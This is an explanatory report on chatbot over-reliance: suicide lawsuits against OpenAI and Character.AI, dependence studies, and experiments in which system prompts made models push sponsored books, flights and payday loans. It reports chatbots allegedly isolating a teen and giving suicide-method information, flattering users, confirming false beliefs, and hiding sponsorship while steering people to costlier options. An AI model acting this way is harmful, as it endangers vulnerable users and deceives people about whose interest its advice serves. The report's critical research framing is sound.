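The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, describes how Adam's use of ChatGPT changed. He began using it regularly in September 2024 for geometry, Spanish grammar and questions about universities. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and the deaths of his dog and his grandmother. He had a few dozen chats a day with it in January 2025 and more than 300 a day by April.

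The Raines allege that the chatbot drew Adam away from his family. When he said he was close only to it and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", and that it had seen everything and was still his friend. They also allege that it gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led his family to step in. They blame GPT-4o's memory for personal details, humanlike expressions of empathy, sycophancy, tendency to prolong conversations and constant availability.

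They also blame changes in OpenAI's rules for the model. By their account, ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide until May 2024, when OpenAI told it to give users a space "to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". They say OpenAI loosened the rules again in February 2025 and made both changes to keep people talking.

The documents their lawyers quote support this only in part. The old rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which does not include all discussion of suicide. The new rule also required the model to encourage users to seek support and offer them crisis resources. Such a rule may keep people in a crisis talking, but it depends on the model continuing to steer them towards help, however long the conversation lasts.

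On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but eventually give an answer that breaks the rules. The Raines' lawyers cite OpenAI's tests of how GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions. The model scored 100 per cent on single messages and 73.5 per cent on longer exchanges, though the longer exchanges may also have been harder in other ways.

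In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models behaved as intended more than 95 per cent of the time in its own test of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to go wrong. At exactly 95 per cent, someone who had one such conversation a day would encounter a failure about every three weeks.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the suit, the company argued that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use. But over thousands of chats, a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still make things worse in other messages. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts matter more than the referrals, because they make it harder to know what would have happened without ChatGPT. ChatGPT could still have contributed,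 since a person already at risk may be easier to harm.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Adam Raine first used a general assistant for homework, but another lawsuit concerns an app made for conversation with invented characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, along with Google and the app's two founders, after the death of her 14-year-old son. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn's summary of her claims, he became addicted to the app, his mental health declined significantly, and he died less than a year after he started using it.

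Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was a service rather than a product, and that users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's speech. The first argument matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, a rule called strict liability. If the chatbot is a service, a family suing the company would generally have to prove that the company was careless.

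In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let many of Garcia's claims go ahead. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the judge treated the app as a product where the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she held that the company could assert its users' free speech rights, but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, stressed that the founders had to remain in the case because of their personal involvement.

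At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would make a valid legal claim. The judge therefore did not find that the app caused the boy's death. A court will probably never make that finding, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and several similar ones.

### Where the cases against OpenAI stand

The Raine case continues as part of a much larger group of cases. Under San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), a judge coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI in February and paused them until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that by August the cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, who approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side.

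The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families say, or a service, as OpenAI says, so the Raines' allegations remain unproven.

One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, his father said the chatbot's talk of "flourishing" had led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. If the family's account is right, the problem continued after OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, a year before his death.

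Even if ChatGPT is a product, the families may find it hard to prove a design defect. Plaintiffs in such cases often point to a safer design that the maker could have used, but National Law Review notes that this approach may not suit language models, because nobody programs a particular reply. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who wrote that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses certain words over others. This helps OpenAI most against complaints about single sentences, and much less against complaints about its written rules or the memory feature, which it chose to switch on by default.

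State governments are pursuing a different claim. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. The main charge in the eight new suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent. A claim about misleading statements may be easier to prove than a claim about a death, since it depends mainly on what the company told the public and what it knew.

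### How ordinary use grows into reliance

Lawsuits describe only cases that ended badly. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 American adults who used general chatbots for emotional support at least weekly. All 18 gave interviews, and some also kept diaries for four weeks, joined focus groups or gave a second interview.

Most participants had started with practical tasks, such as planning or work assignments, and drifted into asking about relationships, venting and even diagnosing themselves. Many did not notice the change. One noticed only after wondering, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" This drift resembles the first stage of the Raines' account, although none of these participants came to comparable harm in the study.

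Many participants had few alternatives. Some had lost their insurance or faced waiting lists of several months. One could not afford $200 for therapy, while a chatbot subscription costs about $20 a month. Others had friends but did not want to tire them with complaints. For most participants, the chatbot filled gaps that other support left, such as the hours when a therapist was unavailable.

Some participants came to depend on the chatbot. In their diaries, they reported sessions of 15 minutes to four hours, sometimes with the chatbot open in the background while they worked or cooked. One man, who had built a romantic companion, noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" when he cut back. Another participant found that the chatbot's constant questions made her spiral, and that talking to a human therapist resolved the problem the chatbot had made worse.

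The participants often knew about these risks. They asked their chatbots to stop flattering them, and some told the chatbots to stop asking questions. They kept using the chatbots anyway, but Vecchione and colleagues argue that this is not evidence of trust. They relied on them partly because they had nothing better.

This makes it hard to call their reliance excessive. Spending two hours a night with a chatbot may be a poor substitute for seeing a therapist but better than brooding alone. It could also keep someone from looking for a friend or a therapist. The researchers cite experimental evidence that prolonged use of a sycophantic AI makes people less satisfied with real social contact.

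The researchers place much of the blame on companies that design chatbots to hold people's attention. Their participants' complaints fit this view, but interviews with users cannot show why a developer built a feature, and the researchers accept that sycophancy may be a by-product of training. They recruited only people who already used chatbots for support, so the study cannot show how many others use a chatbot for work and never start using it for support.

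### The four-week trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment with 981 people by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to nine groups, which differed in mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice). The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

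An early version of the paper reported that voice users ended up somewhat less lonely and less dependent than text users, though this advantage faded at heavy use. A revised version reported no significant effects of the randomly assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes.

People usually cite the finding that participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and spent less time with other people. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this is a correlation. Heavy use may make people lonely, but lonely people also have more reason and time to talk to a chatbot. Loneliness and heavy use could also make each other worse.

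Like the British trial, this one had no group without a chatbot. Most participants also used theirs for little more than the required five minutes a day, far less use than 300 chats would involve. A better test would randomly limit some heavy users' time and compare them with others who carried on as before.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many of its users show signs of serious distress or attachment in a given week. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, which gives these numbers:

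| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These small shares amount to large numbers of people only because ChatGPT has so many users. The yearly number must be larger, but nobody can calculate it from a weekly rate. For suicidal planning, it would be 1.2 million if the same people appeared every week and about 62 million if different people appeared each week.

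The estimates are also sensitive to small detection errors. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 users who had no suicidal plans, these false alarms would come to 0.05 per cent of users, or a third of the reported figure. The system will also miss people who hide their intentions.

Even a perfect count of people who express distress to ChatGPT would not show how many are distressed because of it. In a US government survey, about 1.5 per cent of adults reported making a suicide plan in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. At that rate, 12 million out of 800 million ChatGPT users would make a plan each year without any influence from AI.

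The chatbot may help some of these people, harm others and make no difference to the rest. For example, it could make matters worse for one in 100 of the 1.2 million, which would be 12,000 people a week, and persuade one in 50, or 24,000, to call someone. OpenAI's figures are consistent with either effect, or both. They also leave out people harmed in less obvious ways, such as a user whom a chatbot encourages to cut ties with a sister over a quarrel the user started.

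### Anthropic's study of disempowering conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of influence instead of signs of distress. They used an AI model to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They were looking for conversations that could leave a person with false beliefs, with judgements that were not really their own, or with actions that went against their values. This is how often they found severe cases:

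| Type | Example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's unfounded theory | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | Claude decides for the user whether a partner is a bad person | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | Claude writes a message to a partner, and the user sends it unchanged | 1 in 6,000 |

(The examples are simplified.)

Mild cases of each type were much more common, occurring in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Users often asked Claude what to do and accepted its answer with little resistance.

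At this rate, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The figure cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's, because it is a share of conversations, and one person may account for many of them. It also measures only potential, since in most cases the researchers could not see what the person went on to believe or do, or whether a friend would have told them the same thing. Because the researchers sampled single conversations, they could not follow a user's growing reliance over several months.

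Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings fell below the usual level when there were signs that someone had acted on Claude's judgement or sent its words as their own, and some users expressed regret. But ratings stayed high among people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, presumably because they did not know anything had gone wrong.

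## Sponsored recommendations and advertising in chatbots

A chatbot can learn to flatter users without its developer intending it. Companies can also steer users on purpose, as the maker of the holiday assistant does by favouring hotels that pay for access. In 2026, researchers tested similar arrangements on people and on models, and OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT.

### The book experiment

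Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers secretly picked one in five of the titles on offer, at random, to be "sponsored". Someone whom the promotion did not affect would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. There were five groups:

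- **Search placement:** people used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top.
- **Chat placement:** a chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described every book in neutral language.
- **Persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.
- **Persuasion with labels:** the chatbot had the same instructions, but the researchers warned people about the promotion and marked the books "Sponsored".
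- **Concealed persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
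| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

(The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero.)

The difference between the search and chat placement groups was small and could easily be chance. Instructing the models to persuade had a large effect. If 26.8 per cent of people would have chosen a sponsored book without that instruction, it changed the choice of nearly half of the rest (34.4 out of 73.2). The researchers tested five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no reliable differences between them.

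The chatbots praised the sponsored books lavishly and linked them to what users had said about their tastes. They also attached warnings to the other books or described them in a few flat words. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had described the alternatives this way. This is a correlation, since the models adapted their tactics to each conversation, but it suggests that someone on guard against exaggerated praise may be watching for the wrong tactic. A user who doesn't know a book can't tell whether a lukewarm description of it is biased or deserved.

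Only 22.3 per cent of the persuasion group noticed any bias, and those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had pushed. The published figures imply that about 10 per cent of the chat placement group also reported bias, although the chatbot had described every book to them neutrally. Instructing the chatbot to persuade therefore raised the share of people who reported bias by only about 13 percentage points.

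When the chatbot had to conceal its aim, extra sponsored choices fell from 34 per 100 people to 14, and the number of extra people who noticed fell from 13 to 5. Both fell by about 60 per cent, so the models probably escaped notice mainly by selling less hard. The transcripts support this, because the models personalised less and described the other books more fully.

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The last column of the table shows the small changes that resulted. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, but it is at least as likely that most people did not much care which book they got. About two-thirds preferred a dollar to a book from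 a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, and in pilot tests almost everyone preferred two dollars.

The researchers had also chosen the sponsored books at random from titles that matched the user's request, so these books were no worse on average than the others. People lost little by taking the chatbot's advice, so this was hardly over-reliance in the policy sense. It is much easier to steer someone between two free novels than to make them pay double for a flight. The researchers had also asked people not to look the books up online, which ruled out the obvious way to check the recommendations.

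### What models do for a sponsor

The models in the book experiment were told to persuade, but *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models more freedom. It tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which users normally don't see) suggested that the models favour certain airlines that paid the site commission. The models then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or another that cost about half as much.

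Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. (The developers have since released newer models.) On average, the models recommended it 64 per cent of the time to people who seemed well off and 49 per cent of the time to people who seemed poor. They still recommended it 21 per cent of the time, on average, when the user could afford only the cheaper flight.

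*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two older OpenAI models. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, while the alternative, on a similar schedule, cost $500 to $700. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47 per cent of the time, and the OpenAI models 53 per cent. At the lower rate, travellers who always took the advice would overpay by about $350 on average.

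Only three of these 12 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time, so the effect appeared again but looked weaker. The exact rates are uncertain because another language model classified each reply's recommendation. For the same replies from the ten open models, the average rate was 47 per cent with one classifier and 71 per cent with another.

The replication varied the site's commission only for GPT-3.5, and it had little effect. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent changed how often the model recommended the sponsored flight by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. The model was therefore responding mostly to whether the user could afford the flight. This gives poor travellers some protection, but rich travellers who follow the recommendation still pay more for no added benefit.

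In another of the original tests, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored flight anyway, and GPT-5.1 did so 88 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stops, but when the models brought up a sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average. This rate also depends on which classifier is used. In the replication, two classifiers found concealed sponsorship in 5 per cent and 34 per cent of the same replies.

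In the most serious results, the users were in financial trouble and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest. GPT-5.1 recommended these lenders 71 per cent of the time. In the replication, the ten open models promoted such loans in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. The instruction told the models to "promote" the sponsors, which was firmer than the wording in the flight tests.

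The count also includes any reply that named a lender only to warn against it. The researchers read 30 replies and judged that such warnings inflated the count by less than 2 per cent. A sample of 30 is too small to show that, because even if it contained no warnings, the true share could be as high as 10 per cent. Even at 10 per cent, the models would still have promoted the loans in the great majority of cases.

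### What a user can ask for

The replication also tested whether users could protect themselves by adding a short request to their message. This is how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight:

| Added request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
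| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

(The requests are paraphrased.)

The last request worked better than the operator's own instructions. When the system prompt told GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest, the model still recommended the sponsored flight 26 per cent of the time. In Wu's tests, a similar instruction backfired with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, whose rates of recommending the sponsored flight often exceeded 90 per cent.

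The paper's title attributes the result to the table, but the request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which worked nearly as well without a table. The user had in effect already made the decision, and the model only had to look up the answer. Giving the model this kind of instruction is good advice for anyone buying a flight, where the best option is often the cheapest. It is less useful for choosing a pension or a mattress, because people often ask for advice when they don't know what to compare.

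The request to disregard sponsors does not have this problem, but people will make it only if they suspect that there are sponsors. All the requests were also tested on an easy task, because the model had already been given both flights. In the book experiment, the chatbot searched the catalogue and the user saw only what it presented. A neutral table would not help someone if it left out the best option. The researchers also did not try the requests on the payday loans, where they doubt that comparison shopping would help someone who urgently needs money.

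### Whether knowing the motive protects people

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. In the book experiment, 55.5 per cent of people shown a warning and labels chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 per cent of those shown neither. The labels may have helped somewhat, but the difference could be due to chance, since the reported errors imply a 95 per cent range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The comparison is also a little less secure because the labelled group took part about three weeks after the unlabelled one.

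The labelled group, who could see the word "Sponsored" beside the books, had a detection score of only 35.1 per cent. This may understate how many people noticed the labels, because the researchers asked whether the system had been biased, and only then which books it had favoured. Someone who had read the label and thought the advice fair would have answered no and scored zero. The researchers suggest that many people noticed the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's arguments.

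Disclosure did not protect people in the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues either. The researchers told some participants that their choice of fund would affect the bonus of another participant, who represented their bank. When the bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund, only 35.2 per cent of the participants who had been told this chose the better one, compared with 63.7 per cent of people who had no advice. The same model picked the better fund in 99 per cent of trials when the researchers asked it which was best, so the bad advice was not due to an inability to identify the better fund.

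The disclosure did not identify which choice would earn the bonus, and participants could not know whether the bank's fund was the better one. When it was, the chatbot raised the share of good choices to 90.0 per cent. The bank's fund was better about half the time in the experiment, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On these figures, a bank's chatbot would improve its customers' choices overall if the fund it promoted was right for more than about 52 per cent of them.

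A disclosure therefore leaves out what people would need to know to correct for a bias. In the earlier example of estimating sugar, a judge who was typically off by 20 grams, with an adviser typically off by 10, did best to give the advice a weight of 0.8. Suppose that the adviser also exaggerates by an amount *b*, which the judge does not know and so cannot subtract. The best weight becomes:

best weight = judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + adviser's error variance + *b*²)

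If the adviser exaggerates by 20 grams, the best weight to give the advice falls to 400/(400 + 100 + 400), or 0.44. If the adviser exaggerates by 50 grams, it falls to 0.13. A judge who sees a label learns that the exaggeration, *b*, may not be zero, but not whether it is nearer to 2 grams or 50.

Research on human advisers found that people correct too little for an adviser's conflict of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had participants estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the participants' estimates were high. These advisers suggested higher values, and they exaggerated more when participants knew about the incentive. Participants discounted this advice, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so disclosure made their estimates worse.

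One explanation is that advisers feel free to exaggerate once their listeners have been warned. The models in the book experiment did not do this, as they used nearly the same tactics with and without labels. However, they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) reported that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing could seem like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private or change their minds later. This danger may be smaller with AI than with a human adviser. People probably feel less of this pressure with a chatbot, which they can't offend, and disclosure did not make people significantly more compliant in the fund experiment.

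Some evidence suggests that a profit motive does count against AI. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a paper from a company that monitors how brands appear in chatbot answers, cites a study by Farmer and Harding (2026), which found that explicit signs of a profit motive can make people willing to pay less for products an AI recommends than for products a human recommends. This may not conflict with the book experiment, where the books were free, because people may still choose a product recommended by an adviser with a profit motive but value it less. Some participants in that experiment did give up their books once they learned of the sponsorship.

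People may also trust AI more than humans from the start. In five experiments, Hwang, Lee and Yoon (*Something Smells Fishy*) found that when a message was clearly meant to sell something, people considered it more credible from an AI sales assistant than from a human one. They thought an AI was less likely to have hidden motives. But they were judging the wrong party, because the motive belongs to the company that writes the chatbot's instructions.

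Disclosure seems to change people's opinion of a chatbot more reliably than it changes their choices. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot with no ads, with unlabelled ads woven into its answers, or with the same kind of ads and a disclosure. Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, possibly because a named product makes advice more concrete. When the ads were disclosed, participants found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive.

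About half of the people given the disclosure still noticed no ads. Very few clicked on it, and several asked the chatbot about its advertising instead. Asking is natural in a conversation, but it relies on the chatbot to describe its own conflict of interest. Chatbots may not do so reliably, since models in the flight tests often left out the sponsorship.

### The advertising now in chatbots

Salvi and colleagues note that major AI companies earlier described advertising in chats as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". According to Maier and colleagues, Google extended ads to AI Overviews, the AI answers in its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised ad revenue within six weeks.

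Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, collected the companies' published rules. These were the companies' stated positions in May 2026:

| Service | Stated position |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ads may appear below answers on the Free and Go plans. They carry a label, look separate from the answer and do not influence it. |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads appear below the answer. The whole conversation helps to select them, and an "ad voice" explains the connection. |
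| Google AI Overviews | Ads can appear above or below the answer and, in some markets, within it. |
| Meta AI | Meta may use conversations to personalise ads on its other services. It has disclosed no paid placement in the answers. |
| Perplexity | Users can buy products in the chat, but advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products. |
| Claude | There are no ads beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers and no unsolicited product placements. |

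ChatGPT's advertisers pay per click or per thousand times an ad appears. They compete in an auction that takes account of both their bids and the ad's relevance to the conversation. In this "second-price" auction, the winner pays roughly what it takes to beat the runner-up. Personalised ads may also draw on a user's past chats and responses to other ads.

Qiu and Mei found no public record of any working chatbot that auctions space within the wording of its answers. Researchers have designed such systems, including one in which advertisers bid on each word as the model writes it. Such an ad would be much harder to label because no particular sentence could be identified as the ad.

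### The case for labelled, separate advertising

Chatbots cost money to run, and most users don't pay for them. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures of more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users. Without advertising, a company might offer nonpaying users a weaker model, fewer messages or nothing. People with little money would lose the most, and some of them use chatbots because they cannot afford a doctor or a therapist. Advertising does not yet cover much of the cost, since $100 million a year in advertising revenue is about 11 cents per weekly user, though the early tests reached only some users.

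ASD Online's *AI Shopping's Two-Tier Future* describes a survey of 4,250 consumers in the US, the UK, France and Germany. Forty-three per cent said they would use a free shopping assistant even if advertising influenced its recommendations, while only 27 per cent would pay for an impartial one. Half of those aged 55 and over said ads would lower their trust, compared with about a third of those under 35.

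A much smaller survey by Xu and colleagues suggests the opposite. Of the 48 people they asked in April 2025, 65 per cent called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4 per cent called them acceptable. Many worried that hidden ads would influence them without their noticing. The questions in the two surveys differed, and people may dislike ads but still prefer them to paying, as many do with television.

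Separating ads from answers addresses much of this worry. In the system Xu and colleagues propose, the model writes its answer without ads. A separate program then inserts labelled ads, which the advertisers wrote beforehand, without changing the answer's sentences. The company can check every ad in advance, and advertisers bid on broad subjects such as hotels, so they need not see what users wrote. Labelling also fits US policy, under which an ad is deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it is independent advice.

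Users seem to prefer an ad format close to the one ChatGPT has adopted. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 18,576 human judgements on pairs of answers that differed only in where an ad appeared. People tended to prefer less visible positions, and their preferences shifted towards the end of the answer when the ads were labelled "Sponsored". Advertisers want people to see their ads, so a company that needs more revenue will have a reason to move them up the page.

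The most alarming experimental results come from chatbots that promoted products in their own answers, not from separate ads below them. In the book experiment, sponsored choices reached 61.2 per cent because the chatbot argued for the products. The figure was 26.8 per cent in the chat placement group, which is the closest match to a separate ad, although the sponsored books still came first among the chatbot's own recommendations. An ad below a finished answer should influence people less. The experiments with woven-in ads, biased flight advice and paid fund promotion all tested arrangements that OpenAI's rules forbid.

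General chatbots also don't seem to push products much when nobody tells them to. Tannenbaum searched 279 first replies from 2023 to 2025, all to requests such as "which should I buy", and found no phrases such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". The test is crude, because a reply can favour a product without using such phrases, but the result is consistent with the book experiment, in which chatbots described sponsored and other books alike until the researchers told them to sell.

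The experiments are more relevant to assistants run by shops, banks and travel sites. These businesses write their own instructions for a model, and an instruction to favour certain airlines would look much like the one Wu and colleagues used. Customers may expect a shop's assistant to favour the shop's products, as a human sales assistant would, but a booking site's customers may well think its assistant is comparing all the flights for them.

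Separate ads can still raise problems that a label does not solve. If someone tells a chatbot about their debts and gets a sympathetic answer, a loan ad may appear just below it. Even if the answer is impartial, some of the user's trust in the chatbot could carry over to the lender. Ad income also grows with the number of ads people see, which gives a company another reason to keep them talking. The experiments described here did not properly test either effect. A ban on advertising or a legal duty of loyalty to the user would address these problems more directly than a label.

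It is also hard for outsiders to confirm that ads do not influence answers. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between how likely a product is to appear or win the user's choice with a commercial intervention and how likely it would be without one:

commercial influence = P(product | intervention) − P(product | no intervention)

In the book experiment, random selection makes the second figure about 20 per cent, so the influence of open persuasion was about 41 percentage points. Outsiders could look for a similar difference in a deployed chatbot by sending the same questions many times from accounts with and without ads, after making sure that both accounts used the same model. This could reveal a product that appears more often for users who see ads, but it would miss any bias that the company had built into both versions. Only someone with access to the company's instructions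 and training records could look for that bias.

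## The European Union's rules on over-reliance and manipulation

Models in the payday loan experiments promoted expensive lenders because they were instructed to. Whether a company could lawfully do this to customers in the European Union depends mainly on consumer law and the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Article 14 of the Act concerns the people who oversee high-risk AI systems and mentions automation bias by name. Article 5 bans some kinds of manipulation, and Article 50 requires companies to tell people they are dealing with AI. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it in its work.

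To see what each rule does, suppose a woman tells a general-purpose chatbot that she is behind on her rent. It replies warmly and recommends a lender, without mentioning that the lender pays the chatbot's provider for each new customer. She borrows €500 for a month and pays a €100 fee, although a credit union would have charged €10.

The rules start to apply at different times:

| Rule | Applies from |
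|---|---|
| Article 5: bans on manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50: telling people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| New Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 |
| Article 14: listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14: AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

### Who has to know about automation bias

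*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" that they may rely on the output automatically or too much, especially when the system gives people information or recommendations for their decisions.

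Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that mentions a cognitive bias. They criticise the Act for placing the duty to address automation bias only on providers. A provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer, such as a hospital whose radiologists use AI to read scans, controls the workload, the training and the time allowed for each case.

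Deployers do have a related duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Automation bias does not appear in that article, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could read the two articles together and require deployers to deal with the causes they control.

A system can count as high-risk either because it serves a listed purpose or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers. The listed purposes include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as National Law Review notes. The Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

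Providers can also decide for themselves that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence a judgement that a person has already made. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system even if its provider meant it only to support them, and the provider's decision removes the duty to make anyone aware of that danger.

A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because people ask it about money or health, although one sold specifically to diagnose illness could be treated differently, as a medical device. Someone using a chatbot at home also has no overseer. She makes the decision herself, and the Act does not treat people who use AI for purely personal purposes as deployers.

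In the loan example, if the lender uses AI to assess the woman's credit, that system is high-risk, and the lender's staff will have to be able to guard against automation bias. Oddly, Article 14 gives the woman no such protection when she uses the chatbot that persuaded her to apply, because the chatbot is not high-risk.

### The delay to Article 14

The oversight rules for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the Act, postponed them to December 2027 and set August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

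If a high-risk system is on the market before the rules for it take effect, its operators have to comply only once its design changes significantly. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without complying, as long as it leaves the design largely unchanged. This gives companies a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would help users catch errors. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

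The amendment also weakened the duty of providers and deployers to teach their staff about AI, which did not cover customers in either version. They previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, and now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

### The bans on manipulation and exploitation

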